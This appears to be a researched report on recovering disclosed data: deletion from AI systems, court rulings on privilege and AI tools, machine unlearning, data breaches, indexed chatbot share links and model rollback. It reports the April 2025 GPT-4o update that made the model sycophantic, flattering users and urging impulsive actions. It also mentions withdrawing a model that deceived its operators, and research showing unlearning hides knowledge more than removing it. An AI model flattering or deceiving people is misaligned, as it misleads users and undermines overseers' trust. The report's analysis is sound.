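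Many workplace tools also keep documents in a search index. The tool splits each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the tool finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the model. Deleting a passage and its embedding works immediately, because the tool can no longer find it. Deleting only the text is not enough, because the text can be reconstructed from the embedding. Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, exactly reconstructed 92% of short passages, of roughly two dozen words each, from their embeddings.

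Some assistants also save notes for later conversations. A note such as "the company knew about the brake in 2019" reveals the memo's main point without containing its title or wording, so a search for the memo would not find it. The provider can delete such notes reliably only if the system recorded which document each one came from.

### Does uploading a document end its legal protection?

If a party loses privilege by uploading a document, deleting every copy does not restore the privilege. On February 10, 2026, two federal courts seemed to give opposite answers on whether uploading a document has that effect.

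Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Claude to write reports on his possible defence. He did so after receiving a grand jury subpoena, without his lawyers asking him to. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but decided that against him too.

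On the same day, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment dispute, Patti (2026) rejected the defendants' request for every document about the self-represented plaintiff's use of AI tools. Patti did so partly because they had asked too late, but added that the material was work product in any event and that she had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, since such programs are "tools, not persons".

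The two protections have different waiver rules. A client generally loses attorney-client privilege by voluntarily telling any outsider, whereas work-product protection survives unless the disclosure reaches an adversary or is likely to. Patti's point about tools concerned work product. Rakoff also rejected Heppner's work-product claim, but he did so because no lawyer had asked for the documents and they did not reflect a lawyer's strategy. He therefore did not have to decide whether using Claude would have waived the protection. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over that question, which overstates what Rakoff decided. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* seems more accurate in concluding that both courts applied existing principles to new facts.

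Some disagreement remains. Rakoff thinks work-product protection exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and he declined to follow an earlier New York decision that gave a party's own material more protection. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, sided with Patti. She reasoned that the civil rule covers material prepared by a "party", and that people who represent themselves are their own advocates. She also thought a chatbot user, like a Gmail user, can reasonably expect some privacy even though a company stores the conversation. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and argue that it would strip privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator.

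Rakoff left open that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* adds that a business contract limiting training and disclosure could strengthen a confidentiality claim, though probably not without a lawyer's direction. The brake memo's owner should be in a better position than Heppner because it never chose to give the memo to a chatbot. Its problem is the practical one of removing the memo from the AI system.

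### Court orders that require deletion

Judges have begun trying to prevent that problem. A protective order limits what parties may do with the documents they receive in a lawsuit, and since 2025 several such orders have included clauses on AI. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, sorts them by how they work. The bluntest order, from Minnesota, bans uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. Orders in two Washington State criminal cases allow an AI tool only if everyone who keeps rights to the data has agreed to follow the order, and Bush expects few AI companies to agree.

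Dominguez Braswell instead relied on the user's contract with the provider. Under her clause, a party may give confidential material to an AI tool only if the contract forbids the provider to train on it, restricts disclosure to others, and lets the user delete all of it on request. The party must keep written proof of these terms. She acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools, and so puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. The plaintiff appeared to have uploaded confidential material already, so she gave him ten days to name the tool.

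The broadest restrictions come from *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas by people living near a chemical plant. The defendants wanted to keep everything they produced, even non-confidential documents, out of "open" AI tools, meaning those that train on what users submit. They argued that taking data back from such a tool is "practically impossible". The plaintiffs called this speculative and pointed out that the defendants had offered no statement from a cybersecurity expert. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell sided with the defendants, noting that the plaintiffs had never directly answered the argument. The result is a little odd, since the parties may still post the same non-confidential documents on a public website.

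Mitchell's reasoning also treats storage and training as one stage. A provider can still delete a document it has stored for future training, and removal becomes so difficult only after training. The court was more precise in a May 2026 order in a criminal case, *United States v. Hoskins*. As EDRM quotes the order, the court warned of a "practical inability to claw back or delete data" after a model has absorbed it. The order requires defence lawyers to certify that a tool will not train on the material and that they will ensure the material is deleted when the case ends.

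A user may not be able to promise honestly that confidential files can be deleted from an AI tool. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark suit in which Alan Tillman, defending himself against Airbnb, let OpenAI's Codex read a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman said he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own hard drive. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access was the same as submitting the files. The protective order had required him to certify beforehand that he could delete them from the tool. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Wieland barred him from using AI on the files and set December deadlines for moving them out of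 its reach. That stops Codex from reading them again, but it doesn't remove anything OpenAI may have kept.

### Documents that have shaped the weights

During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts a huge number of weights to reduce it. Each document affects many weights, and many other documents affect those same weights. No single part of the model holds the brake memo, so nobody can simply cut it out.

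A model can retain recoverable text from a document it saw only once, though it doesn't always. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including names and phone numbers. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document. A provider therefore can't assume that a memo is unrecoverable because it appeared only once in the training data.

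How hard it is to remove the memo depends on when it entered training. Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own data. If the memo was in that collection, the company can discard the fine-tuned version, return to the original weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the memo. This removes the memo completely and is often affordable. If the memo was in the training data for the base model, the large general model that companies fine-tune, the company that built it would have to train it again without the memo, repeating the most expensive step in AI development.

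The memo may also have spread to other models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Deleting the first model does not change the second. The provider can check models it trained itself, but it usually has no list of outsiders who trained on its chatbot's answers. Even searching the outputs for the memo's wording might not reveal whether it was passed on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, provided that both had started from the same base model. The experiment shows that filtering by content can miss traits that pass between models, but it tested a preference rather than a document, so it does not show that a memo would spread this way.

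### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. Training involves random choices, so running it twice on the same data gives slightly different models. Researchers therefore call an unlearning method exact if it produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as retraining from scratch without the data to be forgotten.

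*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster way to remove a document than full retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before training reached that document. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With *S* shards and *K* requests spread at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ), which is more than 18 for 20 shards and 50 requests. Sharding also gives up learning from all the data together, which is the source of much of large language models' ability.

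Developers of language models have therefore turned to approximate methods. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to lower the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*,

where η sets the size of each step. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the documents to forget, so the model gets worse at predicting them. Used alone it soon damages everything else, so developers usually train on data they want to keep at the same time. Other methods teach the model to refuse questions about the topic, or scramble its internal activity when the topic comes up. All of these can stop a model from repeating the memo. Whether they remove the memo or merely hide it is a separate question, and most tests suggest hiding.

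Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The fine-tuning data could not have taught the model those other facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

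Compressing a model can unintentionally restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often quantize it, storing each weight with fewer digits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% once they were compressed to four bits per weight. These methods change each weight very little, and four bits allow only 16 different values, so a weight often rounds to the same value it would have had without unlearning.

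*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more promising result. The researchers used a standard method to make a model unlearn a skill, then added random noise to a copy of the model and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned one. The copy learns the unlearned model's behavior but has little chance to pick up knowledge that doesn't show in that model's outputs. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning the skill as well as a model retrained from scratch without the data, and the method used 60–80% as much computing as that retraining. The experiments used small models and removed abilities such as kinds of arithmetic, so they don't establish that the method would remove one memo from a commercial chatbot.

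Most of the failures involve knowledge that a model picked up from many documents, and a memo seen once may be easier to erase. Deeb and Roger found signs that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Even a successful removal is hard to prove. Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training with and without a given document can lead to the same weights. An inspector therefore can't confirm removal by examining the weights alone and needs a record of how the developer produced them.

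### Orders to delete models

Regulators can avoid this uncertainty by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete the images it had shared and anything built from them.

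Such an order removes everything the company itself learned from the data, along with the profit from collecting it improperly. But the systems in these cases were specialised. Deleting a general chatbot because its training data included one confidential memo would destroy a lot of lawful work, and a regulator would probably need a much larger violation to justify it.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. There are exceptions, including for legal claims and free expression. Article 17 would not protect the brake company's secrets, but an engineer named in the memo could invoke it. It is fairly simple to apply to chat logs, but applying it to a model requires deciding whether the weights contain personal data.

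Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because they store statistical relations between fragments of words rather than records about people. On that view, people can demand erasure of the training files and challenge what a chatbot tells users, but not what is in the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024* treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case, and where a company trained a model unlawfully, they may even order the company to erase it. The Board's approach fits the extraction experiments better, since a model that can recite someone's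 phone number effectively contains that number.

Companies often filter a model's answers instead of removing information from the model. The privacy group noyb complained in 2024 that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information, but only by blocking everything about that person. A filter blocks the information on the provider's own service but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

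### What a provider can promise

The most useful promise for the lawyer who uploaded the brake memo is one the provider made before the upload, not to train on the memo and to delete stored copies by a fixed date. The lawyer can then answer the clawback notice truthfully by deleting the conversation and passing on the provider's commitment. Without such a promise, what the provider can truthfully offer depends on whether the memo has only been stored or has also been used in training.

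| Where the document is | What the provider can truthfully promise |
|---|---|
| Conversation | To remove it from the user's account immediately |
| Logs and backups | To erase it by a stated date, unless the law requires the provider to keep it |
| Search index or memory | To delete the text, its embeddings and any notes the system can trace to it |
| Fine-tuned model | To delete that version and repeat the fine-tuning without the document |
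| Base model | To leave the document out of future training and filter answers that reveal it. Only retraining without it can guarantee removal |
| Models trained on outputs | To check and, if necessary, retrain its own models. It can promise nothing about models that others trained |

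## What does a data-breach response recover?

A provider can delete only the copies it controls. After a data breach (the loss, theft or exposure of personal information), somebody else may have a copy, and often nobody knows who. Although theft isn't quite the same as mistaken disclosure, a mistake usually makes the theft possible, and the victims need much the same remedies as if a clerk had emailed their records to a stranger.

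### The steps of a response

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, followed a common course. On February 12, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Change did not detect them until they began encrypting its systems nine days later.

It contained the attack by disconnecting its systems, which also stopped payments to pharmacies and hospitals. At about this stage, a company revokes credentials by canceling passwords, login sessions and API keys (codes that one program uses to log in to another) so that stolen ones stop working.

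Investigators then have to find out what the thieves took, which is often the slowest step. A log may show that someone copied a large file without showing whose records were in it. Change had no usable copy of the stolen files until mid-March. It began mailing letters to patients in late July, and by 2025 it estimated that the breach had affected about 193 million people. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring, which warns people when a new account appears in their name.

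Compensation comes last and can be very small. In 2017, thieves took data on 147 million people from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. The settlement offered up to $125 to people who already had credit monitoring, but it set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. Far more people filed claims, and the FTC warned them to expect much less.

None of these steps gets the data back. Disconnecting systems stops the thieves from taking more, and cancelling credentials makes part of what they took useless. The later steps help people cope with the exposure of the rest.

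### How soon must people hear about a breach?

Most breach laws set a deadline for notification, but they differ in when the clock starts and who must receive the notice.

| Rule | Deadline | Who must receive notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the GDPR | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the breach | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the people themselves "without undue delay" |
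| US: a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days after a company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor | Investors, through a public filing |
| California: state law as amended from January 2026 | 30 calendar days after the organisation discovers the breach or learns of it | Affected residents |

The deadlines suit what each recipient can do with the news. A regulator can start asking questions before anyone knows the full extent of the breach, so the GDPR lets organisations report in instalments. Investors need to know before they trade, and the US rule forbids a company from unreasonably delaying its decision on whether a breach is material. A letter to a patient is not much use until the sender knows what the thieves took, and California allows extra time to determine that or for a police investigation. Change's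 owner, UnitedHealth, told investors about the attack the day after discovering it, and patients began to get letters five months later.

A shorter deadline gives people more time to protect themselves, but it also leads to more and vaguer notices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

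### Which exposed data can be replaced?

What people can do after receiving a notice depends mostly on what kind of data got out.

| Exposed data | Can its owner replace it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Yes, within minutes | Change it wherever the owner used it |
| Payment card number | Yes, within days | The bank cancels the card and refunds fraudulent charges |
| Social Security number | Rarely | Block new credit and watch for false tax or benefit claims |
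| Medical history | No | Check for false insurance claims. Nothing restores the privacy |
| Fingerprint | No | Stop accepting that fingerprint as proof of identity |
| Genome | No | Forbid others to use it against the person |

Even when stolen data can be replaced, a thief can use them to do harm first. A new password locks the thief out of an email account but does not restore the privacy of messages the thief has already read.

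Social Security numbers are hard to replace after a breach. The government issued them to track earnings, but banks and agencies came to treat knowing a number as evidence of being its owner. The Social Security Administration assigns a new one only in limited circumstances, for example to a victim who has tried everything else and is still suffering harm. A new number can also cause trouble because it comes without a credit history. Changing the institutions that rely on the number is more promising, since a stolen one would be worth little if no lender accepted it as proof of identity.

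The same approach works in part for fingerprints. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. A door lock can stop accepting a stolen print, but a border guard abroad could still use one to identify an intelligence officer travelling under another name. Congress ordered at least ten years of free identity protection for the victims, which is longer than usual, but their fingerprints can identify them for life.

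A genome also contains information about relatives, who may never have dealt with the company that lost it. Changing a password does not protect them, so the remaining protection is to ban use of the data, much as a judge can exclude a privileged memo. A 2008 US law bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but it does not cover life insurance, and a ban works only against organisations that a court can reach.

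### Do breach notices reduce identity theft?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made the first serious attempt to measure the effect of notification. They identified two reasons for the laws. One is recovery, since people who know about a breach can protect themselves, and the other is prevention, since companies that must disclose a breach may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment.

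US states adopted these laws at different times, 45 of them by the end of 2009, which allowed a comparison. Romanosky and colleagues counted identity-theft complaints to the FTC in each state for every half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. Slightly simplified, their model was

theftₛₜ = β₀ + β₁·lawₛₜ + controlsₛₜ + θₛ + λₜ + εₛₜ,

where lawₛₜ is 1 if state *s* had a law in period *t* and 0 otherwise. The term θₛ absorbs lasting differences between states, λₜ absorbs national trends, and εₛₜ is the remaining error. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The number of interest is β₁, the change in theft that goes with having a law.

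They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and it is estimated from complaints, which many victims never file. The complaints also include thefts with other causes, such as a stolen wallet, so the fall in breach-related theft alone could be larger. A more important limitation for the question of recovery is that the figure combines the two mechanisms. If companies improved their security but consumers ignored the notification letters, the 6.1% would be evidence of prevention rather than recovery.

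The wording of a law seems to matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before the law took effect. Basic disclosure requirements had small effects. Laws that also required companies to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches raised them by 4%. The increase may have occurred because people who receive too many notices stop reading them. It could also partly reflect more reporting rather than more theft, since people who have just received a breach letter may be more likely to report a theft.

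Embarrassment alone may put little pressure on companies. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied Home Depot, a US hardware chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. They compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, because customers with a rival store nearby could easily shop there instead. Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

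The sales estimate is inconclusive because its margin of error includes a fall of more than 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. The thieves took card numbers, which banks replace, so customers had less reason to be angry than patients whose medical records are for sale.

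### Credit monitoring and credit freezes

Breached organizations usually offer victims free credit monitoring, but there is little evidence that it helps. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that it had found no study of whether people who use such services suffer less identity theft than people who take free precautions themselves. Monitoring also reports a fraudulent account only after a lender has opened it.

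A credit freeze acts earlier, by stopping lenders from seeing a person's credit report. Most lenders will not open an account without checking it. A freeze is free and easy to lift, according to Kiplinger's *Should You Freeze Your Credit Amid National Public Data, Change Healthcare Breaches?*, but people must request it separately from each of the three main credit bureaus. It does not protect existing accounts or prevent false medical claims.

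Few people freeze their credit after a breach. In an Identity Theft Resource Center survey described in *Only 3% of consumers freeze credit after data breach*, 3% of respondents had done so after a breach notice. *Does Experience Matter?* (Blascak and Toh, 2026) used credit records to study freezes after the Equifax breach. It found that people who had already suffered serious fraud were up to 0.25 percentage points more likely to place a freeze than people who had not. That is a relative increase of about 25%, which implies that only about 1% of people without that history placed one.

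People who froze their reports afterwards had fewer accounts and applied for less credit, but their credit scores were no lower, so the fear that a freeze damages a person's credit seems unfounded. Monitoring alone is the weaker remedy, but a company that only mentions freezes can expect almost no one to place one.

A personal notice appears to prompt people to act more than news coverage does. Mikhed and Vogan (2017), in *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, studied a 2012 data theft from South Carolina's tax department. Some of the victims began monitoring or freezing their credit, while people who had only been exposed to news of the breach barely reacted.

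The financial damage to victims is often repairable. Blascak, Cheney and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Fraud Through the Lens of Extended Fraud Alerts*, followed people who had placed a long-term warning on their credit reports after identity theft. The immediate harm to their credit was fairly small and soon passed, and their scores later rose by 12 points. These people had noticed the fraud and done the paperwork, so others may fare worse. Credit scores also don't measure distress or the hours victims spend on the telephone.

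### Paying thieves to delete data

The ordinary response does not get data back, so some victims pay the attackers to delete it. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin to ALPHV, the gang behind the Change attack. The gang's leaders apparently kept the money and disappeared. A partner who claimed to have carried out the break-in complained of getting no share and said they still had the files. In April 2024 another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and posted samples of the data.

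PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for schools across North America, had a similar experience. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy its records and threatened to release data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The company paid and received a video that appeared to show the thief deleting the files. In May 2025 several school boards, including Toronto's, received new demands with samples of the same stolen data. A college student pleaded guilty to the original extortion and was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to repay about $14 million, but those penalties don't establish how many copies of the data remain.

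A video can show someone deleting one copy, but the buyer has no way to check for another. When British police seized the servers of LockBit, a large ransomware gang, in February 2024, they found that the servers still held data from victims who had paid.

These cases can't show how often thieves cheat, because a thief who keeps a promise leaves nothing to report. A gang that plans to stay in business has some reason to protect its reputation, and a hospital that has lost psychiatric records may think even a fair chance of silence is worth paying for. But concern for reputation does not restrain a gang that is about to disappear, and ALPHV closed down with the money. A payment may buy a delay, but it should not count as recovery, and an organisation that decides to pay still has to warn the people whose records were stolen.

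### ChatGPT conversations in search results

In 2025 OpenAI had to clean up an exposure of ChatGPT conversations that didn't involve theft. ChatGPT's share button makes a web page containing a copy of a conversation, and anyone with the address can open it. OpenAI had added a checkbox that also let search engines list the page. Users had to tick it themselves, but *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) describes concerns that some had only meant to send the conversation to friends or family.

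The magazine Fast Company found more than 4,500 such conversations on Google in July 2025. A researcher then collected almost 100,000, including what looked like confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI removed the checkbox and asked search engines to drop the pages. It admitted that the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search*.

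The conversations were exposed through the Wayback Machine as well as search listings. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, uses the Wayback Machine to save copies of public web pages. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google while 110,000 remained in the archive. The Wayback Machine's director said the archive would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but that OpenAI had not made one. Many of the archived copies dated from June 2024 or earlier, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186*. Search Engine Journal dates the checkbox to 2025, so the checkbox cannot explain those copies, and removing it could not have prevented them.

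The problem extended beyond OpenAI. A 2025 post on the site julian-b.xyz, *I scraped every public LLM chat*, describes collecting 143,142 links from six assistants, including Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. 404 Media put the number of archived chats at more than 130,000. Grok's share button had carried no warning, and later that August *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

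### Claude conversations a year later

In July 2026, Reddit users found that a simple Google search brought up Claude conversations that people had shared. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* (2026) counts at least 200 and notes that they also appeared on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Some reportedly contained home addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

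Anthropic replied that it had not given search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody could guess the links. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*), "When someone shares a conversation, they are making that content publicly accessible." *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier on Security, 2026) sums up the company's position as "it's not their problem". Google told Horne (2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*) that website owners decide whether search engines may list their pages.

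Anthropic is right that a link that needs no login opens for anyone, and that it can't stop a recipient from posting the link on a forum. But Claude described the audience as anyone with the link, and Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) observes that users may reasonably take this to exclude people who only search. A user who sends a link to one colleague has chosen to share the conversation with that colleague. If a stranger then finds it through Google, the disclosure to the stranger is still a mistake, whoever posted the link.

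Anthropic also had a warning in 2025, when Forbes reported the same problem. The company said then that users must have posted the links and that it blocked search engines from crawling its site. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and 'Bing'* recounts that one user told Forbes they had never posted theirs. Someone who received the link could have posted it, though.

Blocking crawlers is a poor way to keep a page out of search results, because a search engine can list an address it has never visited if another site links to it. A "noindex" tag tells the search engine not to list the page, but it has to read the page to see the tag. In *Anthropic assume l'indexation de vos conversations Claude par Google*, Belfiore (2026) attributes the July listings to the lack of such a tag. Adding one is easy, so the case for relying on a later clean-up was weak.

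### What the companies contained and what they recovered

The listings for Claude conversations disappeared within days. Anthropic probably used Google's removal tools for website owners, although Belfiore notes that the company described no technical fix. But Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* found that documents and small apps made with Claude were still listed on the Monday, when the conversations no longer were, and Mishcon de Reya could still find some in mid-August.

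Removing a page from search results contains a disclosure by making the page harder to find, but it does not delete the page. Nolan found that many of the exposed Claude links still worked for anyone who had them. In 2025, the researcher who gathered 143,142 links used the Internet Archive only to find the addresses, then downloaded the conversations from the AI companies' own sites after Google had stopped listing the ChatGPT ones. Users could also easily assume that deleting a conversation from their ChatGPT history removed its shared page, but Search Engine Journal warned that the page stayed online.

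The archived ChatGPT pages eventually became inaccessible. In *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, a journalist who gives his name as Hakan describes finding 101,464 of them and downloading them with a script. He had saved more than 10,000 before he paused, and when he returned a few days later, the archive refused every request. This removed another source of copies but did not affect the ones he had already saved.

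In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also collected 142,808 conversations from five assistants for research, using software to remove names and other identifying details. They argue that people who create a share link show "a clear intent for public visibility". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission that users shared things by accident. The researchers' precautions reduce the harm, but automatic filters miss some details, and a story about someone's workplace can identify its author without a name.

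Full recovery was possible in two situations. If nobody else had opened or copied a page, disabling the link restored the user's privacy. If a conversation exposed a credential, its owner could cancel it. The 2025 researcher found identifiers for Amazon cloud keys and an access token for another AI service. Mishcon de Reya advises treating all such credentials as compromised and changing them, including building entry codes. It also advises saving links and logs before asking anyone to remove a page, since they may be the only evidence of what was exposed.

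Both repairs require the user to know about the exposure, and an ordinary breach response would notify them. But if users who share a chat are choosing to make it public, as Anthropic maintains, there is arguably no breach to notify them about. Two Grok users did not know their conversations were on Google until Forbes contacted them.

Everything else now has to be removed copy by copy. A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), held 244,484 conversations from nine assistants in September 2026, more than 100,000 of them dated to that year. Its maintainers approve each researcher's access by hand. To have a conversation removed, a person can post its link on the dataset's discussion page, and the maintainers will delete it at the next weekly update and erase the earlier versions. Researchers with access must agree to delete any conversation when told that it has been removed. This is a small,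 private version of a clawback, but it binds only the people who accepted those terms, and the person in the conversation has to discover the dataset first.

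## What does withdrawing or rolling back a model undo?

A developer whose hosted model is giving out something it shouldn't can change the model for every user at once, because it runs on computers the developer controls. The maintainers of a chat dataset, by contrast, have to remove conversations copy by copy. The developer can roll back the model, which means replacing it with an earlier version, or withdraw it, which means ending or suspending access. Both work well for stopping further harm but much less well for repairing harm already done.

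### How a developer replaces a hosted model

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, a routing program passes it to a machine running one version of the model. The developer normally keeps the weights of earlier versions, along with the filters and system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation) used with each. To roll back, the developer sets the routing program to use an older version. The old weights have not changed, so the model behaves as it did before the update.

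Developers often release a new version in stages, starting with a small share of users. This limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose a service handles *v* messages a day and the new version makes a mistaken disclosure with probability *p* per message. The expected number of disclosures before a rollback is then

*v* × *p* × (s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …),

where sᵢ is the share of messages that the new version answers in stage *i* and tᵢ is the length of that stage in days. Take the 2.5 billion daily messages and the invented error rate of one in a million from the first section. A version that goes to everyone at once and runs for four days makes about 10,000 mistaken disclosures. If it goes to 1% of users for two days and 10% for the next two, it makes about 550. The comparison is a little generous to staged release, because it assumes that the developer notices the fault equally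 fast. In the 1% stage there would be only 25 disclosures a day among 25 million messages, and the developer might not notice them at all.

A developer can make some repairs quickly without changing the model, such as editing the system prompt or switching on an existing filter. Training a corrected version takes longer. Rolling back is most useful when the latest update introduced the fault. It achieves nothing if the older version has the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who is unsure whether it does may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

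### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used both a quick edit and a rollback in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day because it wanted to keep the service stable.

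OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead. A staged release exposes faults that users dislike or that the developer measures, so this one did not expose the model's flattery.

### Five corrections and four stages of response

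Rollback and withdrawal are among the repairs a developer can make. O'Brien and colleagues, who argue for preparing such repairs in advance, sort them into five kinds of "deployment correction".

| Correction | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks some users, or admits only approved ones | Keeping access for emergency services while cutting off everyone else |
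| Frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications | Slowing the mass production of misinformation |
| Capability limits | Filters outputs, removes features or retrains the model | Blocking code that looks like malware |
| Use restrictions | Forbids risky applications or cuts off tools | Stopping the model from browsing the web |
| Shutdown | Removes the model from the market, cuts its power or destroys it | Withdrawing a model that has deceived its operators |

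They also divide the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. In one of their examples, a user gets the model's help designing a dangerous pathogen. During preparation, the developer decides what evidence of this would trigger a response, who may order one, and what customers will use in the meantime. During monitoring and analysis, it looks for that evidence and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it first contains the incident, perhaps by disabling one account, and then changes the model so it no longer gives such help. Recovery and follow-up include testing the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring service, and finding out why earlier checks missed the problem.

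If only the chief executive can shut down a model, it keeps running until the chief executive is available. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line could pull a cord to halt production. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the leader of a security team shuts down a misbehaving model before dawn without waiting for anyone senior. Giving more people this authority makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild corrections, such as filters, and a high one for shutdown.

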